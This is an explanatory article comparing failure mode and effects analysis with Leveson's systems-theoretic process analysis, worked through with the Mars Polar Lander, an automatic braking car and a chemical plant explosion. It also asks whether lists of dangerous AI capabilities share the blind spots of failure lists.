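# Component failure analysis and systems-theoretic hazard analysis as models for lists of AI risks

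## What is the difference between a part that fails and a system that is unsafe?

Hazard analysis is the search for the possible causes of an accident before it happens. Engineers do it for aircraft, chemical plants, medical equipment and spacecraft, ideally while they can still change the design. They have two main methods. In the traditional method, they divide the system into parts and list how each can fail. In the newer method, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, they start from the outcomes they want to prevent and work out how control over the whole system could become inadequate. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) also list dangers in advance, and their lists may share the weaknesses of the engineers' lists of failures.

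### The basic terms

A kitchen with a gas boiler illustrates the vocabulary. The boiler takes its air from the room and sends its fumes up a flue.

A loss is an outcome that is unacceptable to stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system. In the kitchen example, the loss is carbon monoxide poisoning. In their handbook for practising engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) count death, injury, damaged property, pollution, a failed mission and leaked information as losses.

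A hazard is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, will lead to a loss. Carbon monoxide collecting in the kitchen is a hazard. It harms nobody while the house is empty, but it will if somebody is asleep inside with the windows shut. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they control the system but usually not its surroundings. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, the designers of a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, but they can influence whether radioactive material escapes.

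A component failure is a part not doing what its specification requires, such as a boiler whose igniter no longer sparks.

Reliability is the probability that a part, or a whole system, will do what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions. Engineers usually calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If a boiler needs a pump, a valve and an igniter, and each has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the winter, the chance that all three last is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent. A spare pump raises the boiler's chance to about 98 per cent. The calculation does not measure harm, and it is correct only if the parts fail independently. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose parts did not fail independently. In 2013 its battery malfunctioned, which also cut the power to the system that should have cleared the smoke.

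Safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to the whole system and arises from how the parts interact, so nobody can determine it by examining any part alone. Weight is not emergent, since one can weigh the pieces and add up the results. Suppose the owner of the kitchen seals the draughty windows and fits a strong extractor fan over the stove. An inspector who tested the boiler and the fan separately would pass both, but the fan lowers the air pressure in the room and can pull fumes back down the boiler's flue.

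### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars brought Washington State's ferries to a standstill even though nothing had broken. A local rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as a parked car does on a moving ferry. The cars would not start on arrival, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. The only loss was of transport, but more reliable devices would not have prevented it, because they would also have disabled the cars.

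Older machinery is often designed to move to a safe state when a part fails. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst brake line stops the train. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to STOP if the cable broke. Passengers may well call such a railway unreliable, since every burst line causes a delay. The designers gave up some reliability for safety, and an engineer who counted only breakdowns would score that choice as a defect.

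### The Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander is the best-known example of a loss without an obvious broken part. When it reached Mars on 3 December 1999, it stopped transmitting, as planned, before it entered the atmosphere, and it never resumed contact. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed NASA's Mars programme, appointed a review board. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traced the probable cause to software that shut down the descent engines too early.

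The three landing legs swung out at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read every sensor 100 times a second and treated two successive positive readings from any one leg as a touchdown. The software had to react quickly because the lander could tip over unless the engines stopped within about 50 milliseconds of landing. It required a signal from only one leg so that a dead sensor on another could not keep the engines running, but this also allowed a false signal from any leg to stop them.

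Swinging the legs out jolted the sensors and produced such a signal. In tests, the signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. Readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always gave two positive readings in a row. The software then stored a touchdown for that leg and did not erase it when the jolt ended.

About a minute later, the lander would have come down to 40 metres, the altitude at which the software was first allowed to stop the engines. The software then checked the sensors, and would have ignored any that still read "touchdown" in mid-air as faulty. But the jolt was long over, so the sensor read correctly and passed as healthy. All three conditions for shutting down the engines were now met: a stored touchdown signal, a healthy sensor and an altitude at which shutdown was allowed. The lander would then have fallen freely and hit the ground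 at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

Engineers later deployed the legs of a sister lander twice at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines. The board had little doubt about its explanation, but it could not exclude others, such as a loss of control during the descent, because the lander sent no data on the way down. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), from a separate inquiry, concluded that premature shutdown was almost certain if the lander got as far as firing its descent engines.

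Leveson and Thomas use the lander as a case in which no part failed, but the official findings only partly support this. The sensors behaved as sensors of that kind do, and some of the engineers knew about the false signal. Whether the software failed is harder to say. The requirements for the whole system prohibited any use of the sensor data above 12 metres, a limit that the project later changed to 40. JPL's board found that engineers left this rule out when they turned those requirements into a specification for the software. The code therefore met the touchdown requirements that remained but broke a requirement for the whole system. The board wrote of "software errors", and the NASA team named inadequate software design and systems testing as the underlying cause. Leveson and Thomas also write that the programmers chose to start reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor,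 but in the board's account the early start was itself a system requirement.

Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck permanently on, the sort of failure that would appear on a list of component failures. The software marked the sensor as bad, ignored it and landed correctly, which gave the team some confidence. Nobody tested the software with a working sensor that gave a brief false signal. In June 1998, a test deployment of the legs with the flight software running might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the deployment.

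Analysts who looked for failures did think of the event. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, more than 50 senior specialists at JPL drew up a fault tree for the landing, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the faults that could produce it. The tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin, the contractor, then explained to the specialists how the software worked and what tests it had passed, after which they had no remaining concerns. An engineer testing the next lander eventually found the flaw by accident, when he pressed the touchdown button too soon, let go, and saw the engines cut out anyway.

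The board used "failure" in a wide sense when it listed "engines stop too early" as a potential failure mode. In that sense, every accident contains a failure by definition, so the claim that failures cause accidents doesn't help an engineer decide where to look. In the narrower sense, a part fails when it departs from its specification, so an accident may instead come from an incomplete specification.

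### Accident models

An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, argue that every method of hazard analysis is based on one. The model matters because nobody can examine everything that might happen in a complicated system. Analysts need some idea of what kinds of causes to look for before they start, and they will rarely find other kinds.

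In the chain-of-failures model, an accident is the end of a sequence in which each failure or error directly causes the next. The analyst therefore looks for parts that can fail, and prevents accidents by making those parts more reliable or by putting barriers between one failure and the next.

In the model of inadequate control, an accident happens when nothing keeps the whole system's behaviour within safe limits. A failed part is one of several possible reasons for this. The analyst therefore looks for those limits, the people and devices that should enforce them, and the circumstances in which they would not do so.

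Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers examine a system component by component, is based on the component-failure model. Leveson calls the systems-theoretic model STAMP and the analysis method she built on it STPA.

The first model works well for a rupturing tank. Moisture enters, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. An engineer can break this sequence with a coating, thicker walls or a screen. The model works badly for the lander, because an analyst looking for failures asks what happens if a sensor sticks on or goes dead, and the design handled both. An analyst looking for inadequate control asks when the command to stop the engines would be dangerous, which is any time before landing, and what could lead the software to issue it then. Those questions lead to the stored signal, provided the analyst learns how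 the sensors behave when the legs deploy. The specialists with the fault tree lacked this kind of information, and switching models does not automatically supply it.

Leveson's main reason for changing models is software. Electrical and mechanical parts wear out, and engineers can estimate how often. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that software contributes to losses mostly by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. Her model still includes failure chains as a special case. But it is so broad that analysts can describe nearly any accident afterwards as inadequate control, just as they can nearly always find something to call a failure. The model is useful only if it helps analysts find more dangers beforehand, and trials are needed to test that.

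### Lists of dangerous abilities

A capability list names AI abilities, such as help with biological weapons, that a developer or regulator tests for as signs of severe risk. The AI systems being tested are increasingly general. A generally capable system performs well across an open-ended range of tasks, including many that its developers did not plan for. The lander's touchdown logic, by comparison, had six variables and controlled one decision.

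A capability is different from a failure, since an AI model that gives a poisoner correct chemistry has done a task well. If lists of capabilities resemble lists of failures, the resemblance must be in how people make and use them. In both cases, people name the items in advance, examine them mostly one at a time, and use the results to judge the safety of the whole system.

A list of dangerous abilities could have the same blind spots as a list of failures, in two ways. Harm might come from a combination of ordinary abilities and circumstances that nobody listed, just as the lander accident came from a working sensor and a stored reading. Or the right item might be on the list, but the assessors might clear it because they knew too little about the conditions in which the system would operate. There is also good reason to think the comparison could fail. If every route to a severe loss required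 at least one of the listed abilities, testing for those abilities would give warning even if the people who wrote the list had not foreseen how the accident would unfold.

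## How does failure mode and effects analysis work, and what can it not see?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each way that each part of a system could fail, called a failure mode, and trace its consequences up to the whole system. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak, and each of these gets its own row on a worksheet.

*Applying System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to Hazard Analysis* (Song, 2012) traces failure mode and effects analysis to the US military, where engineers used it mainly in aerospace. Ford applied it to manufacturing and assembly in the 1980s. The best-known military version is the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which the department withdrew in August 1998. In a comment on a Quality Digest history of the method (2024), Richard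 Harpster wrote that many people still consider the 1980 standard the forerunner of today's standards, and that it still appears as a requirement in military quotations.

The current international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018). The C in FMECA stands for "criticality", a ranking of failures by severity and often by frequency. The standard applies to hardware, software, processes that include human action, and the interfaces between them. It is meant for every industry and contains no specific guidance on safety.

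### The procedure

Engineers begin by defining what the system has to do, in what conditions, and what will count as a failure. They divide the system into components and draw diagrams of how these depend on one another. For each component, they state its function and list its failure modes, their probable causes and their effects.

Analysts record the effects of a failure at several levels, because the effect of a failure in one part is a failure mode of the larger part that contains it. If a worn seal makes a pump leak, the leak is an effect of the worn seal and a failure mode of the pump. The leak may then leave an engine without coolant.

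The military standard includes a checklist so that engineers don't overlook the less obvious failure modes. For every function, they must at least consider whether the item could operate too early, fail to operate on time, operate intermittently, fail to stop on time, lose its output or give a degraded output.

Engineers next set priorities. Under the military standard, they assign each failure mode to one of four severity categories, from "catastrophic", which covers deaths and the loss of an aircraft or ship, down to "minor", which means an unscheduled repair. Many companies instead rate how severe the effect is, how likely the failure is, and how hard its cause is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. The engineers then decide what to change in the design, starting with the worst rows, and work out what effects the changes will have.

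The military standard also allows two ways of dividing up a system. In the hardware approach, engineers list physical items from the drawings. In the functional approach, they list what the system has to do and ask how each function could go wrong, which suits systems that are too complicated, or too early in their design, to break down into individual items. The standard excludes software, but engineers have since extended the functional approach to it. Song gives typical failure modes for software: a function doesn't run, it gives a wrong result, the program crashes, or it exceeds its internal capacity. Engineers can do a coarse analysis when they choose the software's architecture, and a detailed one once they have at least an outline of the code.

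### A car that brakes by itself

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an imminent crash and brakes if the driver does not react. They put together their description of the system from patents and published research.

The system has a radar, a camera and motion sensors that detect objects ahead, and other sensors that measure the car's speed, steering and pedal positions. A collision controller combines these readings and estimates the probability of a crash. If the risk is high, a warning indicator alerts the driver. If the driver responds in time, the system resets. Otherwise, the collision controller signals two other controllers. The brake controller calculates the necessary pressure and applies the brakes, and the engine torque controller reduces the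 engine's torque to almost zero. The driver can also brake harder by pressing the pedal during automatic braking, which switches the system off for the rest of that encounter.

One member of the team, who had experience with safety-critical systems, filled in a worksheet of 21 rows. Three of them are shown here as columns, so that the entries are easier to read:

| | Collision estimate | Warning | Manual braking |
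|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Collision probability estimator | Warning indicator | Brake system |
| Function | Calculate the probability of a collision | Alert the driver | Switch from automatic to manual braking |
| Failure mode | Wrong estimate | Warning does not appear | Manual brake does not activate |
| Cause | Software defect in the calculation, or in how it allows for the surroundings | Software defect | Software defect in handling events or queues |
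| Effect | Risk of hitting the vehicle in front | Driver unaware of the danger | Improper braking, possible crash |
| Severity (1–5) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Occurrence (1–5) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Detectability (1–5) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 |

A severity of 5 is catastrophic. An occurrence of 1 means a probability of 0.01 per cent, and a 5 means 50 per cent. A high detectability rating means that the cause is hard to find. The 4 for manual braking means that reviews and tests have only a 20 to 39 per cent chance of catching the defect. The paper defines this scale the other way round, but high numbers are bad in the worksheet and in the explanation of its scores. The product of the three ratings can range from 1 to 125. No row scored above 80, and the planned remedy for both of the 80s in the table was functional testing and a code review.

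### Why the scores can mislead

The wrong estimate and the manual brake failure both score 80, so a team that prioritized by score would treat them as equally urgent, even though only the second has the highest possible severity.

The tie depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The ratings are ordinal, meaning they put things in order but don't measure the distance between them, like places in a race. Suppose the team called the top level of severity 10 instead of 5 and changed nothing else. The levels would stay in the same order, but the manual brake failure would score 10 × 4 × 4, or 160, twice as much as the wrong estimate. If the team renumbered the top level of detectability instead, the wrong estimate would score 160 and the manual brake failure 80. Neither change reflects any difference in the car. This is why Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal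 Scales* that multiplication isn't defined for ordinal ratings.

The occurrence scale has the same problem. The manual brake failure is rated 4 for occurrence, which means a likelihood of about 10 per cent. That is a thousand times the likelihood for a rating of 1, but it makes the score only four times as high.

Different combinations of ratings can also give the same product. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 multiply to 24 in any order, so a severe failure that tests will easily find can score the same as a mild one that they will probably miss. PTCOG (2026), an international group for particle radiotherapy, used risk priority numbers in its safety analysis but conceded that a larger number does not reliably mean a higher risk, particularly when a failure is severe but rare.

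In one row of the car worksheet, an attacker impersonates one of the car's sensors and could manipulate the brakes. This row has a severity of 5, an occurrence of 1 and a detectability of 3, so it scores only 15, less than the missing warning. Sulaman and colleagues cite it as a case where the score is misleading. The low rank would be reasonable if the probability really were 0.01 per cent, but nobody can estimate an attacker's behaviour the way they would estimate wear on a brake disc. The probability of software defects is similarly hard to estimate, and the team based its occurrence ratings partly on how complex each component was.

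Krisper also points out that a team can lower the score by improving detection, although the hazard stays the same. This objection is stronger when detection only means noticing a failure after it happens than it is for the car. There, detection means finding a defect during development, so engineers can correct it before the car reaches the road.

The car industry has largely accepted the criticism. In 2019 its American and German associations published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). Engineers use a row's three ratings to look up how urgent it is, with the most weight on severity. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another industry standard, introduced the same approach. The tables remove the multiplication, but they still depend on the same three judgements and rank only the rows that somebody has thought to write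 down.

### What the method does well

FMEA works best on hardware. Physical parts fail in a limited number of ways, engineers have often seen them before, and tests or field records show how often each one occurs. Going through the parts one at a time also identifies all the single points of failure, which are parts with no backup whose failure would bring down the system.

The worksheet stays useful after the design is finished. Under the military standard, every row has an identification number that links it to the system's diagrams, so an engineer can later trace a failure mode to the part, the drawing and the decision made about it. Maintenance staff can use the rows to plan inspections, diagnose faults and decide which repairs to prepare for. The safety benefit depends on when engineers do the analysis. The foreword to the military standard says the greatest criticism of the method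 was its limited use in improving designs, mainly because engineers did the analysis too late or in isolation from the designers.

### Combinations of failures

Some failures are tolerable alone but dangerous together. If the car's warning indicator fails, the automatic brakes can still prevent a crash, and if the automatic brakes fail, the driver still gets a warning and can brake. If both fail, the driver has neither a warning nor automatic braking.

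FMEA mostly leaves out combinations of failures. Under the military standard, engineers treat each failure as the only one in the system. They must also consider a second failure if the first would be undetectable, and identify combinations of failures that could be catastrophic. In principle this covers the dangerous combinations, but there are usually too many possible combinations to examine.

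A system of 20 components with 5 failure modes each has 20 × 5 = 100 rows for single failures. For pairs, there are 190 ways to choose two different components and 5 × 5 ways for both to fail, which makes 4,750 rows. For triples, there are 1,140 ways to choose the components and 5 × 5 × 5 ways for them to fail, which makes 142,500 rows. At ten minutes a row, a team could finish the single failures in about 17 hours. The pairs would take about 790 hours, and the triples nearly 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. If the order of the failures matters, there are twice as many pairs and six times as many triples.

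Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Semi-Automatic FMEA Supporting Complex Systems with Combinations and Sequences of Failures*, report that in practice engineers consider even a partial analysis of combinations of failures too complex, laborious and costly. Price and Taylor (2002), in *Automated multiple failure FMEA*, note that computers can generate the rows, but engineers could not read, understand and act on them all. They therefore use approximate failure rates to pick out the most likely combinations. This is sensible for wiring or pumps but much less helpful for software, which doesn't wear out at a rate engineers can look up.

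Another solution is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from one unwanted event, as the Mars Polar Lander specialists did. Bell Telephone Laboratories developed it in 1962 for the Minuteman missile. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) gives the example of a tank with two pumps, either of which could fill it alone. Each pump has four possible causes of failure, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of causes that would leave the tank without enough water. The analyst can ignore every combination that doesn't lead to this event, but has to choose the event first.

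### Hazards in which nothing fails

Even a table of all 100 single failures, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples would omit any hazard that arises while every part works as specified, because every row describes at least one failure.

Such a hazard could easily arise in the car. Suppose the specification counts any pressure on the brake pedal as a response to the warning. A driver sees the warning, touches the pedal lightly and expects the car to do the rest of the braking. The sensors measure the distance correctly, the risk estimate is right and the warning comes on time. But the system registers the touch as a response and resets, as its designers intended, and the car hits the vehicle in front.

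None of the 21 rows describes this accident. One row covers automatic brakes that don't activate because of a software defect, and another covers a collision avoidance system that keeps running when it should stop. In this accident, the system stops when it is supposed to. The military checklist would prompt engineers to consider a reset that comes too early, but they would judge "too early" against the stated requirements, which the reset meets. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of specialists likewise looks for ways a system could deviate from its design specification.

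A team with a broad view of failure might still find the problem. The international standard allows engineers to include human actions, so they could treat the driver as a component and add a row for "brakes too gently". But drivers have no specification that would mark gentle braking as a failure. The team would add the row only if they already suspected that gentle braking is dangerous in this design, which the analysis was supposed to reveal.

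The worksheet can include a faulty specification as a cause. One row lists "erroneous specification or implementation" as the cause of an error in calculating an object's speed, but an engineer can't act on this because it would fit almost any program and doesn't identify which requirement is wrong. In 17 of the 21 rows, the cause is or includes a software defect, usually with only a few words about where it might be. The premature touchdown signal on the Mars Polar Lander's fault tree was similarly unspecific. In STPA, which Sulaman and colleagues also applied to the car, analysts instead ask when each controller's commands would be dangerous.

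## How does systems-theoretic process analysis work?

Leveson built systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her model of accidents as the result of inadequate control.

### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, engineers keep a system safe by enforcing safety constraints, which are conditions the system must meet, such as keeping the pressure in a reactor below a certain level. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly, so a spare pump, a maintenance procedure, a law and an insurance policy can all be controls.

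The basic unit of the model is a feedback loop. A controller, which can be a person or a computer, sends commands to the process it controls. Actuators, such as brakes or valves, carry out the commands. Sensors measure the result and send feedback to the controller, which then chooses its next command.

The controller selects commands by applying a rule, called the control algorithm, to its process model, which is its representation of the state of what it controls. This is a mental model in a person and the values of some variables in software. A command can follow correctly from the process model and still be dangerous, because the process model may be wrong. On the Mars Polar Lander, the software had wrongly recorded a touchdown, and stopping the engines is the right command after a touchdown.

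Process models often go wrong because feedback is missing, late or misleading. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz in which pilots kept breaking the brake pedals. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when the aircraft stops, but the simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Adding the missing feedback to the software was a better solution than buying stronger pedals.

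### Controllers above controllers

Most systems have several control loops, arranged in a hierarchy. Air traffic controllers instruct pilots, pilots direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts. Managers and regulators are controllers too. In the model, an arrow from one controller to another means only that the first can give the second instructions. The instructions may not arrive, and the recipient may not follow them.

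Leveson uses this hierarchy to explain a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid hydrocarbon. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

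The operators had increased the heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They considered alarms and pressure fluctuations normal during a restart, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They and the designers also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

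Similar incidents at other Shell plants could have corrected the belief. Leveson could not tell from the accident report whether the designers at Moerdijk knew about them. Government inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right written procedures and made only a few spot checks on whether staff used them.

### Step 1: Name the losses, hazards and constraints

Two published analyses apply STPA to automatic braking in cars. Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues analysed a collision avoidance system in *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (2014) and later applied FMEA to the same system. Sharma, Flores and colleagues analysed emergency braking in a self-driving car, where no driver is involved, in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (2019). An analyst could combine ideas from both in a small STPA of the car with a driver.

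The analyst starts with two losses:

- L1: People in or around the car are killed or injured.
- L2: The car or other property is damaged.

Next come the hazards, each linked to the losses it could cause:

- H1: The car is closer to something ahead than the minimum safe distance (L1, L2).
- H2: The car slows so sharply that its occupants could be hurt or the vehicle behind could hit it (L1, L2).

"Brake failure" would not count as a hazard here, because it is a possible cause of H1, and naming one cause so early makes it easy to overlook others. "Unsafe braking" would be too vague. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage.

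The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. The car must keep at least the minimum safe distance from anything ahead, and it must not slow so sharply that it endangers its occupants or the vehicle behind. A further constraint is that if the car does get too close, it must detect this and reduce the force of any collision.

### Step 2: Draw the control structure

A control structure is a model of who or what directs which process, and what feedback comes back. It shows functions rather than wiring. Engineers normally draw it as a diagram with commands going down and feedback going up, but a table can hold the same information:

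| Controller | Commands | Information it needs | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approve or recall a model of car | Whether the system prevents crashes | Test results, accident reports |
| Manufacturer | Set the braking rules, update the software | How the system performs on real roads | Test drives, complaints, accident reports |
| Driver | Brake, accelerate, steer | Distance ahead, whether the car is braking by itself | View of the road, warning indicator, feel of the car |
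| Collision controller | Start or stop automatic braking, reset | Distance, speed, the driver's response, how quickly the car can stop | Radar, camera, speed sensor, pedal sensors |

The brake and engine torque controllers would come below the collision controller in a fuller version.

To fill in the table, the analyst gives each controller responsibilities based on the constraints, then works out what information the controller needs and what feedback could supply it. The collision controller is responsible for starting to brake early enough, so it needs information about how quickly the car can stop. That depends on the road surface, but none of the feedback in the last row measures the road's grip. The analyst can therefore spot this possible flaw before examining any commands.

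### Step 3: Find the unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. It can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the collision controller's braking command:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not command braking when the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted | H1 |
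| Provided | The controller commands braking when the road ahead is clear | H2 |
| Provided | The controller commands too little braking for the distance left | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The controller commands braking when it is too late for the car to stop at a safe distance | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes before the car has slowed enough | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The controller keeps braking hard after the obstacle has moved away | H2 |

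Every entry needs a context, because engineers would never design a system with a command that was always dangerous. The context must be the real situation, not the controller's belief about it. False beliefs belong in the next step, as possible causes.

The analyst lists an unsafe control action even if the design has a safeguard against it, because Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method, in which the safeguard may not work either. For example, the analyst would list a missing automatic braking command even though the driver might still brake in time.

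An STPA analyst examines the reset command the same way. It is unsafe for the collision controller to reset when the driver is braking too gently to avoid a crash. The FMEA worksheet had no row for this accident, but the analyst can find it by judging the reset against H1, the car being too close to something ahead, rather than against the specification.

In their STPA of the system, Sulaman and colleagues found 14 commands or events that could be inadequate. They linked these to 22 hazards and rated 16 of the hazards catastrophic. Missing and late signals mostly led to catastrophic hazards, while early ones never did. Two team members did the analysis and the other two reviewed it. With the diagram already available, this step took a week of part-time work, and finding the causes took another two weeks.

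They used the terms more loosely than Leveson and Thomas do. For example, they counted the sensors' status signals as commands, although these are feedback. Leveson and Thomas consider such mix-ups mostly harmless, because the analyst looks at missing and delayed feedback in the next step anyway.

### Step 4: Build the loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how a hazard could arise. The analyst asks why a controller would issue an unsafe command and why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

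Consider a braking command that comes too late. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer has assumed that the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, as it can on a dry road. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

If the minimum safe distance is 5 metres, the controller must start braking 30 metres from the obstacle. On a dry road this works as planned.

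On a wet road, the car might slow by only 5 metres per second every second, so it would need 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The controller still starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle. Over that distance, the square of the car's speed falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, so the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.

Every part met its specification. The radar measured the distance correctly, the controller applied its rule, and the brakes responded at once. The command was correct for the dry road that the process model assumed, but too late for the actual road. Leveson and Thomas list feedback that does not exist in the design as one possible cause of a wrong process model, and the control structure showed this gap.

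The closest entry in the FMEA worksheet was a defect in how the software accounts for its surroundings. STPA leads the analyst to a specific piece of missing information, but only if the analyst knows that stopping distance matters and varies with the road.

One possible solution is for the controller to always brake early enough for a wet road. On a dry road, the car would then start braking 45 metres from the obstacle and stop 20 metres short of it. The controller would also brake more often for obstacles that the driver was about to steer around, which could cause H2, dangerously sharp slowing. Engineers could instead add a way to estimate the road's grip, but they would then have to analyse how that estimate could go wrong.

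In the scenario for the unsafe reset, two controllers each have a wrong model of what the other is doing. The driver's mental model is that the car is braking, and the collision controller's process model is that the driver is braking hard enough. Possible remedies are to measure how hard the driver is braking before resetting, and to tell the driver clearly when automatic braking is unavailable.

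Other scenarios are ordinary component failures. The radar may stop working, so the controller never registers the obstacle. Or the controller may send the right command, but a hydraulic leak leaves the brakes without pressure.

### Failures and lists in STPA

STPA therefore covers component failures and also produces lists. Leveson and Thomas give an example in which an aircraft's automatic brakes do not come on after landing because the controller's process model still shows the aircraft as airborne. The list of possible causes includes wheels turning too slowly as they skim over a wet runway, a filter delaying the speed signal, and a failed sensor, of which only the last is a component failure.

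FMEA takes its rows from the system's parts or functions, while STPA analysts work back from losses, through hazards and commands, to the causes. The STPA list therefore leaves out failures that cannot contribute to a loss, but it can include dangerous behaviour that involves no failure. Analysts can also use the links between the lists to check for gaps. If an unsafe control action leads to none of the listed hazards, a hazard is probably missing.

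Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, not by how often failures occur. STPA therefore does not rank the scenarios by probability, and engineers do not have to invent a failure rate for software. Engineers can rank the scenarios by the losses they lead to, but they need another way to decide which to address first if dozens lead to the same loss.

In practice, an STPA can also become something like a failure list. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write down single causes such as "sensor failure", without a scenario, are essentially doing FMEA. Sharma and colleagues came close to this. They drafted twelve scenarios, found that the causes began to repeat after three, and kept only the basic ones. To find causes, they combined four parts of the control loop with four problems (missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed information) and four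 reasons (spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements or a communication failure). Analysts can generate the resulting 64 combinations quickly and consistently. But the combinations would not include the wet-road scenario, because none of the four reasons covers a system that was never designed to obtain information about the road's grip.

### What completeness means

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". A controller either gives a command or does not. If it does, the command may be wrong for the situation, or it may be acceptable but come at the wrong time or last the wrong length of time. The types therefore cover every way a single command can be unsafe, but an analyst can still misjudge a command or overlook one.

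*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) puts the search for unsafe control actions into mathematical form so that a computer can do part of it. Each unsafe control action is written as (S, T, CA, C), where S is the controller, T is whether it provides the command, CA is the command, and C is the context. The main example is a train whose door controller (S) provides (T) the open-door command (CA) while the train is moving (C). Engineers check separately for commands that come too early or too late.

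A context is a combination of values for several variables. For the car's braking command, an analyst might use two variables: whether an obstacle is within braking distance (yes or no), and how hard the driver is braking (not at all, weakly or adequately). That makes 2 × 3 = 6 contexts. The controller can provide or not provide the command in each, so the computer would list 12 possibilities. The analyst would then delete the harmless ones.

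The same list can reveal conflicts in the design. If providing a command and not providing it are both hazardous in the same context, no rule for the controller can be safe. In Thomas's example, a fire breaks out on a moving train. Opening the doors could let passengers fall out, but keeping them shut could trap passengers with the fire. The designers have to change something other than the rule, for instance by giving passengers a way into the next carriage. The car has a similar conflict if an obstacle is close ahead and a lorry is close behind.

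The generated list contains every unsafe control action only for the controllers, commands, variables and values that engineers have entered. Thomas's claim that they only have to remove items from the list, never add any, holds within those limits. The car's 12 possibilities do not distinguish a wet road from a dry one. Adding the road surface would double them to 24, but the computer cannot detect that this variable is missing. Thomas takes the variables from the hazards, and neither H1 nor H2 mentions the road. The lorry is also left out until somebody adds the traffic behind the car as a variable. A collision controller has only a few commands and a manageable number of relevant conditions, but it is uncertain whether anyone could list either for a generally capable AI system.

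Sulaman and colleagues likewise concluded that the quality of an STPA depends directly on the quality of the control diagram and on how much information about the system the diagram includes. The scope that analysts set at the start matters too. Sharma and colleagues recognized that braking distances depend on speed, weather and road surface, but they excluded the effect of tyre condition from their analysis. Worn tyres, like a wet road, can make a car stop too late.

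## Do systems-theoretic analyses find hazards that failure lists miss?

Most published comparisons between STPA and older methods favour STPA, but STPA's developers carried out many of them. Sulaman and colleagues cited this as a reason for further trials. They compared FMEA and STPA on a collision avoidance system and concluded that the two gave similar results.

### Two analyses of one car

Sulaman had already analysed the car with STPA, so Beer, who had worked in software testing for about 25 years, did the FMEA. He used the same documents but did not read the STPA results. The two analyses took roughly the same time. Sulaman then matched the hazards on the two lists, and Beer checked the matches.

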